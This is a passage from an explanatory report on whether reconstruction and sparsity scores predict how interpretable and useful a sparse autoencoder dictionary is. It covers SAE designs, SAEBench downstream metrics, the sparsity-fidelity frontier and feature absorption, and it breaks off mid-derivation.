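# Do reconstruction and sparsity scores predict whether a sparse dictionary is interpretable and useful?

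## Sparse dictionaries and the scores used to judge them

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions that researchers use to try to break down the internal state of a neural network. A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it computes a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, the list has 2,304 unlabelled entries. A sparse dictionary approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person would recognise, such as French text or the profession of nursing. This is difficult to check, so researchers train dictionaries on quantities that a computer can calculate quickly, and they disagree about how much good results on those quantities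 matter.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a hidden unit of the network that combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. The simplest way to read a network would be to go through its neurons one by one and note what makes each respond. Early interpretability researchers did this and found neurons that responded to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recounts the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

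Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition. In this explanation, a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so each concept gets a direction that runs across many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. The overlaps do the network little harm because any one input involves only a few of the concepts, but they make single neurons hard to interpret because each contributes a little to representing many concepts. Early measurements were consistent with this. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

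As of late 2026, this diagnosis is disputed. Cammarata, who worked on some of the original evidence, now argues that most of the apparent mixtures had more ordinary causes. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main role if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons in another open model have a single dominant role, though some are polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as learned dictionaries do. If these results hold up,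 they remove part of the original reason for building dictionaries. But they don't settle how to tell a good dictionary from a bad one, and many dictionaries describe the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output), which has no neurons of its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The dictionary approximates the activation vector x as a fixed offset plus h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …, where d₁, d₂ and so on are the dictionary's directions and nearly all the coefficients h are zero for any given token. Each direction, together with the rule that sets its coefficient, is called a latent. A dictionary usually has far more latents than x has entries. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) went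 up to 16 million for GPT-4.

The usual way to learn the directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that tries to reproduce its own input. It has an encoder, which turns x into the coefficients, and a decoder, which turns the coefficients back into an approximation x̂:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

W and b are weights and offsets that training adjusts. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent either has a positive value (it "fires") or is silent. The columns of W_D are the directions. Training lowers a loss with two terms:

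$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, sums the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. Training also keeps the directions at a fixed length, because otherwise the penalty could be reduced by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate.

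Suppose, in a toy example, that activations have two entries, one for how red a thing is and one for how triangular, and that a red triangle gives (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs this exactly with two latents, at values 3 and 4. A dictionary that also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct it exactly with one latent, at value 5. The penalty is 7λ for the two-latent code and 5λ for the one-latent code, so training favours the single "red triangle" latent.

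People want few active latents, but a count of them changes in whole steps and so gives training no gradient to follow. The L1 penalty is used as a substitute because it sums the latents' sizes, which does provide a gradient. However, as Gao and colleagues note, it pulls every positive value towards zero, including those that ought to be large.

Neither term of the loss measures interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues explain that researchers optimise sparsity and reconstruction instead because nobody has a list of the features a language model really represents, so they cannot check a dictionary against one. Training also cannot optimise interpretability directly, because judging whether a latent makes sense requires looking at many passages of text, and no formula can compute that judgement from one activation vector. Language models can now imitate the judgement, but slowly. Karvonen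 and colleagues' procedure takes about nine minutes to score a sample of 1,000 latents from a finished dictionary, whereas training needs a new signal at every step of a run over 500 million tokens.

### The proxy metrics

Four quantities do most of the work in comparisons between dictionaries: L0, reconstruction error, explained variance and the spliced-in loss. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one token:

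$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{number of latents } j \text{ with } h_j \neq 0]$$

A lower L0 means sparser activations. Published dictionaries mostly have an L0 between 20 and 200. At an L0 of 80, a dictionary of 16,000 latents uses about one in 200 of them on a typical token.

Reconstruction error is the average squared distance between x and x̂. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers often divide it by the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation x̄, and subtract the result from 1. That gives explained variance:

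$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

A dictionary that always output the mean would score 0, and one that reconstructed its input perfectly would score 1. Formulas differ slightly between papers. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in the numerator, so a constant offset in the reconstruction doesn't affect the score. The two versions agree when the average error is zero.

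A reconstructed activation vector can be nearly right in this sense and still be wrong in the part the model relies on. The spliced-in loss checks for that. Researchers run the language model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, and measure how well the model then predicts the next token. They use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token. Some papers report only the increase in loss over the unmodified model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, uses that increase alongside L0 and explained variance.

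Loss recovered rescales the spliced-in loss. Its upper end is the untouched model, and its lower end is the model with the activations at that layer set to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{zeroed loss} - \text{spliced-in loss}}{\text{zeroed loss} - \text{untouched loss}}$$

If a model has a loss of 2.0 normally, 12.0 when the activations are zeroed, and 2.2 when the reconstruction replaces them, loss recovered is (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 0.98. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a score of 0 corresponds to the zeroed model, which barely works. At a loss of 12.0, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about six in a million, and nearly any reconstruction does better.

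The extra 0.2 nats may be a large drop in quality, since language models need enormous amounts of training to reduce their loss by the last fractions of a nat. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but GPT-4 with the dictionary spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. In a forum thread, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that the best dictionaries of that time typically reduced a model's effective training compute by more than nine tenths. He argued that the linear scale hides this drop because an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Converting loss to compute is imprecise because the curve relating them is hard to determine for a given model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, raised that difficulty in the same thread and said he normally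 uses the plain change in loss.

Loss recovered is also misleading when comparing dictionaries from different parts of a model. If a dictionary for a single attention layer causes the same rise in loss, from 2.0 to 2.2, but zeroing that layer raises the loss only to 2.5, loss recovered is 0.60 instead of the 0.98 above. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) recommends recording the raw losses as well for this reason. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the raw rise for standard SAEs across nine open models ranged from 0.08 nats in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 nats in Pythia-6.9B.

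### The frontier and the architectures that compete on it

Sparsity and reconstruction trade off against each other, so a single pair of scores is weak evidence about a method. The tradeoff can be plotted with L0 on the horizontal axis and loss recovered, or explained variance, on the vertical axis, with one point for each trained dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues targeted six values of L0 for each design, doubling from 20 to 640. The line through a design's points, called the sparsity–fidelity frontier, climbs steeply at low L0, where each additional active latent improves reconstruction a lot, and flattens as reconstruction nears perfect. A design whose line lies above another's reconstructs activations better with the same number of active latents.

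The comparison is fair only between dictionaries of the same size. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation vector, so it could reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent and still explain nothing. By contrast, principal component analysis, a classical method, reconstructs Gemma-2-2B's activations exactly but uses roughly all 2,304 of its components on every token.

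Most new SAE designs have aimed to raise the frontier. The ones that recur in the literature are these:

- ReLU: the design described above, with an L1 penalty.
- Gated: separate parts of the encoder determine whether a latent fires and how strongly, which reduces the shrinking effect of the penalty.
- TopK: the encoder keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, so k fixes L0 and the penalty disappears.
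- BatchTopK: the same rule applied across a batch of tokens, so some tokens use more than k latents and others fewer.
- JumpReLU: each latent has its own learned threshold, and values below it become zero.
- p-annealing: the penalty changes shape during training, from the L1 sum towards something closer to a count.
- Matryoshka: smaller dictionaries sit inside larger ones, like the Russian dolls, and training requires each of them to rebuild the activation by itself.
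- Matching pursuit: the encoder picks latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the others have left unexplained.

### What a good dictionary might be good at

Calling a dictionary good can mean three different things. It can mean that the dictionary is readable, so a person who sees where a latent fires can tell what the latent is for. It can mean that the latents correspond to the features the model represents. Or it can mean that the dictionary helps with a task, such as finding a concept in text or removing it from the model's computation. The red-triangle latent from the toy case is readable. But if the model represents colour and shape separately, the latent doesn't match any of the model's features, and it doesn't help someone who wants to remove redness and leave shape alone.

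Only on artificial data can anyone check a match with true features directly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from a known list of directions, trains SAEs on them, and pairs each learned direction w with at most one true direction d so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The mean correlation coefficient is the average similarity over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} |w \cdot d|$$

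L is the number of learned directions and N is the number of true directions, and every direction has length 1. For example, two pairs with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 give an MCC of 0.8. Another score, F1, checks whether each latent fires on the same inputs as the true feature it best tracks.

Because the true features of real language models are unknown, researchers use downstream scores, most of which SAEBench collects in one suite. Karvonen and colleagues use the word "proxy" for sparsity and reconstruction. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls the downstream scores "proxy metrics" too, since they also stand in for a comparison with the true features. That usage is fair, but this report uses "proxy metrics" only for L0, reconstruction error, explained variance and spliced-in loss, to separate them from the downstream scores they might predict.

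The automated interpretability score tests whether a latent's behavior can be described in words. A language model sees passages on which the latent fires and writes a description of it. A second model uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages the latent will fire on. Four of these come from text where it fires and ten from random text. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over many latents. Answering "no" every time would score about 0.71, because about ten of the 14 answers would be right, so the useful range of scores is narrow. Descriptions that are too broad can also score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" got a high score under an earlier version of the test.

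K-sparse probing tests how well a dictionary's latents can identify a concept that people chose in advance. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers, and here it may use only the k latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples. If the concept is "this text is in French" and a single latent identifies it with 95% accuracy on new texts, the dictionary has a latent that closely matches the concept. SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks of this kind, and a later variant, sae-probes, uses 113.

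The absorption score looks for a particular failure, feature absorption, in which a general latent goes silent wherever a more specific one fires and carries its meaning. Researchers train a probe for the first letter of a token, which gives them a direction p in the activations for, say, "starts with S". They identify the dictionary's main latents for that letter and add up how much each group of latents contributes along p:

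$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} h_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} h_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{\text{main}} h_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

If the "starts with S" latent supplies 1 unit along p on the token "short" and a latent for the word "short" supplies 3, the token scores 0.75. A token scores 0 if the main latents account for the whole letter signal. The overall score is the average over all tokens whose first letter the probe gets right. SAEBench reports one minus this average, so higher is better.

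RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. Researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy selected latent values from Tokyo to Paris, and let the model continue sentences about Paris. The cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes, such as Paris's country becoming Japan. The isolation score is the share in which other attributes stay the same, such as its language remaining French. The disentanglement score is the mean of the two, so 0.70 for cause and 0.90 for isolation give 0.80. An intervention that changed nothing would get about 0.5, because its cause score would be zero and its isolation score nearly 1.

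Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that researchers have deliberately spoiled. They train it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so that it picks up gender along with profession. Then they set to zero the latents most strongly tied to gender, often 10 or 20 of them, and test the classifier on a balanced set:

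$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here A is accuracy, and the oracle is a classifier trained on the profession alone. If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80 and the oracle reaches 0.95, SCR is 0.5. SCR is negative if the removal lowers the classifier's accuracy.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes at once. Researchers train one probe for each profession in a group, zero the latents most important to one of them, and compare the damage:

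$$\text{TPP} = \text{mean accuracy drop on the targeted probe} - \text{mean accuracy drop on the other probes}$$

Suppose removing the "attorney" latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 0.20 and the architect and dentist probes' accuracy by 0.02 on average. TPP is then 0.18. Karvonen and colleagues print the formula with its signs reversed but treat higher scores as better, which matches Chanin's wording. Zeroing is a stricter test than RAVEL's swap. Swapping a few well-chosen latents may be enough to change the model's answers even when the concept has many more, but zeroing removes a concept only if it covers all of the concept's latents. In SAEBench's remaining task, unlearning, researchers set latents linked to hazardous biology to negative values and check that the model fails biology questions while keeping its other knowledge.

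On a single dictionary the scores can look very different from one another. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives these for one ReLU dictionary of 64,000 latents, trained on the open model Qwen3-8B:

| L0 | Loss recovered | 1 − absorption | Automated interpretability | Probing, k = 1 | RAVEL | TPP, 20 latents | SCR, 20 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 379.4 | 0.966 | 0.924 | 0.740 | 0.722 | 0.490 | 0.180 | −0.386 |

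Loss recovered is high, but the RAVEL score is about what an intervention that does nothing would get, and removing the latents thought to represent gender or sentiment made the biased classifiers worse. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining such a row of scores into one number, because the scores differ in scale and noise and any weighting would be arbitrary.

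## The case for reconstruction at a given sparsity as the guide

Most researchers who build sparse dictionaries compare designs on the sparsity–fidelity frontier. Of two dictionaries with the same size and L0, they prefer the one that reconstructs activations better. The forum post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, which criticises this practice, notes that nearly all work on SAEs includes the frontier plot and that the reasoning seems intuitive, since a model with lower error is normally better. On this view no single L0 is correct, and researchers choose one according to how much reconstruction they will give up for fewer active latents.

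Four claims support using reconstruction at a given sparsity as the guide. First, a dictionary that misses much of the activation cannot explain the model. Second, good reconstruction from few latents requires directions that match recurring structure. Third, past designs that improved reconstruction at a given sparsity maintained or improved interpretability. Fourth, the measures take little compute, cover every latent and vary little between runs.

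### What a dictionary leaves out

A dictionary's latents cannot describe what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a model represents that a user is a child, and finds no latent for it. If the dictionary reconstructs activations almost perfectly, then either the information is spread over several latents or the activations don't contain it. If the dictionary leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, the information may be in that fifth, so the failed search is only weak evidence that the activations lack it.

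This causes trouble when researchers trace which latents lead to which outputs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that an early and fairly successful attempt still left many "error nodes" in its diagrams, which represent the difference between the true activations and the reconstructions and which nobody can interpret.

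In Gao and colleagues' experiments, at least part of what smaller dictionaries missed was something the model used. When they held L0 fixed and changed only the dictionary's size, a lower reconstruction error went with a smaller rise in the model's spliced-in loss, along a smooth curve. An error that doesn't affect the model's predictions doesn't raise this loss. The relationship between reconstruction error and loss did not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training. They suspect that some of the missing part is noise, because reconstruction error seemed to approach a floor above zero as dictionaries grew.

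Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, make the point more formal. They ask whether a dictionary's version of a model says anything reliable about the original, and derive a bound:

$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta$$

R(M) is the original model's expected loss on new text. R(h_G) is the loss after splicing in reconstructions that use only a fixed pool of latents, collected beforehand from other text. ε is the average gap in loss between the original model and the spliced one, η is the chance that a new passage needs a latent outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible gap. If the three terms on the right are 2.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the original model's loss is at most 2.6. The published version adds margins for estimating each term from a finite sample.

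The bound is informative when it falls below the loss of a predictor that guesses uniformly among all tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained informative bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the later layers gave tighter bounds, mainly because dictionaries reconstructed them better and the remaining errors grew less on their way to the output. A poor reconstruction can make ε so large that the bound is uninformative.

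They also leave aside whether people can interpret the latents, which is right because the bound doesn't measure that. Principal component analysis would have an ε of zero because its reconstructions are exact, even though they are dense. Reconstruction can be informative about interpretability only when L0 is limited.

### Why few latents need the right directions

Suppose an activation with 768 entries is the sum of 3 concept directions out of a possible 10,000. A dictionary that contains those directions can rebuild it with 3 latents. A dictionary of random directions would in general need 768 latents to rebuild it exactly, so with only 50 it would leave a large error. To keep the error low across billions of tokens with 50 latents per activation, a dictionary has to contain directions that recur across activations.

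*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) connects this argument to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions and combine them by addition. If that hypothesis is right and only a few concepts are present at a time, sparse coding is the appropriate method. It searches separately, for each activation, for a small set of directions that add up to it. An SAE instead trains an encoder to find these directions in one step.

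There is mathematics behind the hope that the sparsest code is the true one. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, draw on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has parts. If N sources exist, at most K are active at once, and the activation has M entries, then the active sources are recoverable when M is larger than roughly

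$$K \log \frac{N}{K}$$

In their basic test, 3 of 16 sources are active and the activation has 8 entries. The expression comes to about 5, so 8 entries should be enough. The theory also assumes that the directions are known and don't overlap too much.

When the directions are unknown, the evidence comes from experiments. O'Neill and colleagues generated activations from known sources and trained several methods on them without using the sources in training. Sparse coding had slightly lower reconstruction error than the SAE at nearly every L0, and its latents also tracked the true sources better at every L0. But the data consisted of independent sources in fixed numbers, so it satisfied the argument's assumption by construction.

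Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on random numbers with no structure, in 768 dimensions and with 32 active latents. Error fell as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with around −0.26 on real GPT-2 activations of about the same width. At those rates, doubling the dictionary removes under 3% of the error on noise and about a sixth on real activations. A larger dictionary therefore improves reconstruction mostly when the data has structure for the new latents to match.

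This supports the claim that a dictionary finds recurring structure, which is weaker than the claim that it finds the model's own features. Red triangles recur, for example, and a single "red triangle" latent lowers L0 even if the model represents colour and shape separately. Critics of the training objective make this point. Later sections examine their argument and the tests for whether dictionaries with good scores found the right features.

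### Interpretability as the frontier rose

The historical part of the case starts with Gated SAEs. In a ReLU SAE, the L1 penalty can shrink latents well below their correct values. If a latent should be 1 and λ is 1, training minimises (1 − h)² + h, which is lowest at h = 0.5, so the dictionary reconstructs half of what it should. Gated SAEs instead apply the penalty only to the part of the encoder that decides whether a latent fires. At many places in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs recovered the same share of the loss as ReLU SAEs with about half the L0, even though the ReLU SAEs had 50% more latents to make up for needing less compute to train.

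Correcting the latents' activation values explains little of this gain. When they kept a ReLU dictionary's directions and refitted only the scale and threshold of each latent, they closed only a small part of the gap. They concluded that Gated SAEs learn better directions, the kind of improvement that comparing reconstruction at a given sparsity is supposed to detect.

They then had five people rate 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rate 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters saw the latents in random order and didn't know which design had produced them. They wrote an explanation for each latent if they could find one, and marked it as interpretable (2), maybe (1) or not (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of .060. This doesn't establish that Gated latents are more interpretable, but it makes a large loss of interpretability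 unlikely. Defenders of the frontier already count that as a gain, because if 50 latents reconstruct an activation as well as 100 did, and each is as interpretable as before, the explanation of a token is half as long. When Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues announced the design, they called it their team's preferred way to train SAEs.

Gao and colleagues relied on automated tests to judge TopK. One uses Neuron to Graph, a program that describes a latent as a set of short token patterns. The program takes a passage on which the latent fires, trims it to the shortest ending that still triggers the latent at half strength or more, and tries replacing the remaining tokens with wildcards. Recall is the share of the latent's firings that the patterns predict, and precision is the share of predicted firings that occur. At the same dictionary size and similar L0, the patterns for TopK latents had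 over 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents, and slightly lower precision (more than 0.9 times as high).

Their most interesting test joins readability to reconstruction, since a dictionary could reconstruct well with unreadable latents or have readable latents that capture little of the model. It goes as follows:

1. Neuron to Graph writes a description of every latent.
2. The descriptions, without access to the real activations, produce a simulated value s for each latent on new text.
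3. Each latent's simulated values are multiplied by a constant that brings them as close as possible to the real values a.
4. The decoder turns the simulated values into a reconstruction, and researchers measure the spliced-in loss.

The constant in step 3 is

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,a]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

If a description predicts a value of 1 on two tokens, and the latent is 4 on the first and 0 on the second, then c is 2 and the simulated value is 2 on both. This is too low on the first token and too high on the second, and both errors carry over into the reconstruction.

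On GPT-2 small, latents simulated with Neuron to Graph explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens could, and larger and sparser dictionaries gave a lower loss. The result for size matches the frontier, where larger dictionaries also do better at a fixed L0. Ordinary reconstruction gets worse when fewer latents fire, but the loss with simulated latents improved, presumably because sparse latents are easier to describe. That is a good reason to judge reconstruction at a given sparsity instead of by itself. However, Neuron to Graph captures only very simple patterns, so a latent for an abstract idea counts as unexplained even if a person would find it clear.

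Gao and colleagues also used two measures that need no description. For probing, they took 61 yes-or-no questions about text and recorded how well the best single latent answered each one. TopK generally did better than ReLU. For the sparsity of effects, they removed one latent at a time and recorded how the model's score for every possible token changed over the next positions. If v is the list of changes and n its length, the measure is

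$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\sum |v_i|}{\sqrt{\sum v_i^2}}\right)^2$$

If 10 of 100 entries change by the same amount and the rest don't change, the effective fraction affected is 0.10. Removing a latent affected an effective 10–14% of the entries, compared with 60% for removing one raw entry of the activation, so latents have much more specific effects.

Most of these scores improved with dictionary size. Descriptions worked better when fewer latents were active (lower L0), but removing a latent had narrower effects when more were active, until L0 approached the width of the activation. A separate set of explanation scores, on 400 latents per dictionary, showed no clear trend.

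In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) repeated the human study for JumpReLU on a larger range of dictionaries. They trained Gated, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. At a given sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed as well as or better than the other two, but JumpReLU and TopK had more latents than Gated that fire on over 10% of tokens. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 dictionaries, and the three designs received similar marks. A language model, Gemini Flash, then wrote explanations for 1,000 latents in each of 154 dictionaries and used them to predict the latents' values. The predictions correlated slightly better with the real values for JumpReLU than for Gated, though latents within each design differed far more than the designs did. An untrained dictionary with random weights scored markedly lower than all three, but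 still above zero. The scores are probably too high for every design, because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations.

O'Neill and colleagues supply the strongest case of interpretability rising along with the frontier. They first proved that the usual encoder has a built-in limit. Suppose three sources, of which two can be active, feed an activation with two entries. The encoder computes three numbers from those two, so its outputs before the cutoff lie on a plane, and no plane allows it to pick the correct pair in every case. An encoder with an extra layer has more freedom. They trained both kinds on GPT-2 small with 16,896 latents, along with a version of sparse coding, and had GPT-4o write and test explanations for 500 latents from each:

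| Method | Normalised error | L0 | Latents that never fire | Median explanation score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with an extra layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | about 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The encoder with an extra layer reconstructed better with fewer active latents, and its latents were much easier to explain. This counts against the common worry that a powerful encoder would produce features the model doesn't use, although an explanation score can't rule that out. O'Neill and colleagues say the reason for the gain needs investigation. The comparison also covers only one layer of one small model.

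*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that briefly fine-tuning finished dictionaries to lower the spliced-in loss substantially improved sparse probing and RAVEL scores for ReLU designs. Results on the other downstream scores were mixed and depended on the design.

The evidence supports "no worse" more firmly than "better", and most of it comes from small studies of a few designs. Later sections check it against newer designs and a wider range of scores.

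### Cost and coverage

Downstream scores need a judge, a list of concepts or both. Karvonen and colleagues report that automated interpretability takes about nine minutes for 1,000 latents. At that speed, scoring all 16 million latents of Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary would take 100 days. A random sample gives a fair average much sooner, but it would usually miss a small group of bad latents. Reconstruction error and L0 cover every latent that fires on the test text, and they don't depend on anyone's idea of which concepts matter. Gao and colleagues describe their own probing score as noisy and based on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Defenders also hold that reconstruction scores barely change between repeated runs, whereas Chanin found the downstream scores noisier than the field had assumed. A later section examines this comparison.

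Smooth, cheap numbers also let researchers plan. Gao and colleagues fitted the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries as a function of the number of latents n and the number active k:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The right-hand term is an error floor that increasing n cannot lower. With their fitted constants, doubling n reduces the rest of the error by about 11% when k is 32 and about 14% when k is 128. Nobody has a comparable formula for readability.

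These advantages help explain why the frontier still comes first in new releases. In 2026 researchers at Alibaba published dictionaries for its Qwen3 models. They chose JumpReLU because earlier work had shown a slight gain on the frontier, and the evaluation in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* starts with the tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity. For Qwen3-1.7B it covers 28 layers, three places in each layer, two dictionary sizes and two values of L0, or 336 combinations. The evaluation found weak spots: fidelity dropped in layers 2 to 4 for two of the three places, and the larger dictionary for the attention output of layer 2 captured unusually little variance. The paper then tests whether latents can steer the model into refusing requests.

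### Necessary but not sufficient

Researchers who improved the reconstruction-sparsity frontier mostly make modest claims for it. In the Gated study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues call L0 and loss recovered "only imperfect proxies". In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that it is unclear how well even their interpretability ratings track what makes a dictionary useful. Gao and colleagues write that the end goal is to find features useful for applications, not to improve the frontier.

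Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench around the same moderate position, that good reconstruction at a given sparsity is necessary but not sufficient for a good dictionary. They accept that optimising for it has produced interpretable latents but consider it a flawed proxy, so SAEBench reports the reconstruction-sparsity frontier alongside downstream scores. Because the frontier doesn't determine which L0 to choose, they use the downstream scores for that and suggest values between 50 and 150 as a reasonable compromise across most tasks. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also recommends reporting reconstruction together with other checks, because the error can level off while two training runs still produce different decoder directions.

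Taken literally, the moderate position does not justify the common practice of choosing a design because its reconstruction-sparsity curve is slightly higher. A necessary condition can rule out a dictionary that loses too much of the model, but it does not determine which of two dictionaries that meet it is better. The common practice requires the stronger claim that small gains on the frontier keep bringing better latents.

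## The case that the training objective rewards the wrong latents

Critics of the frontier accept that it once helped people find good dictionaries, but argue that it becomes a worse guide the harder people optimise for it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on problems in the design of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates only roughly with skill, so the tallest candidates are often not the best players. The paper also describes a worse case, in which optimisation pushes the measure into a range where the correlation no longer holds, often with little warning.

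How much this matters depends on which version of Goodhart's law applies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the real goal, and strong when it is harmful. If only the weak version held for sparse dictionaries, researchers would waste some effort on small gains on the reconstruction–sparsity frontier. The critics argue that the strong version holds and that some of these gains come from making latents worse.

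The law can apply both when a dictionary is trained and when researchers choose among designs. In a typical run, training adjusts the weights about 244,000 times (500 million tokens in batches of 2,048), each time in a direction that should lower reconstruction error or the sparsity penalty. Researchers then compare the finished dictionaries on the frontier and keep the design that does best. A better loss function wouldn't fix this second step, because researchers who rank designs by the frontier would discard a loss that produced better latents at slightly worse reconstruction.

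### Why a latent for animals might skip birds

Suppose a model represents "animal" with a direction a and "bird" with a direction b, both of length 1 and at right angles. Animals come up on 10% of tokens, including the 2% where birds come up. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each concept, and both fire on a bird. An absorbing dictionary has a "bird" latent whose direction is a + b, and a second latent that fires on every animal except birds.

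| Token | Share of tokens | Activation | Faithful: latents firing | Absorbing: latents firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, not a bird | 8% | a | 1 | 1 |
| Bird | 2% | a + b | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (L0) | | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so their scores differ only in that the absorbing one is sparser. A person who uses the absorbing dictionary's "animal" latent to find animals will miss every bird. The automated interpretability test could easily fail to detect this, because the error shows up only if one of its ten random passages contains a bird.

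Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure feature absorption and proved that the training loss favours it. They describe a range of dictionaries with a number δ that runs from 0 (faithful) to 1 (fully absorbing). As δ rises, the specific latent's direction becomes b + δa, and the general latent's value on a bird falls to 1 − δ. The two changes cancel, so reconstruction stays perfect throughout. The L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

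$$p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta) + p_{\text{general only}}$$

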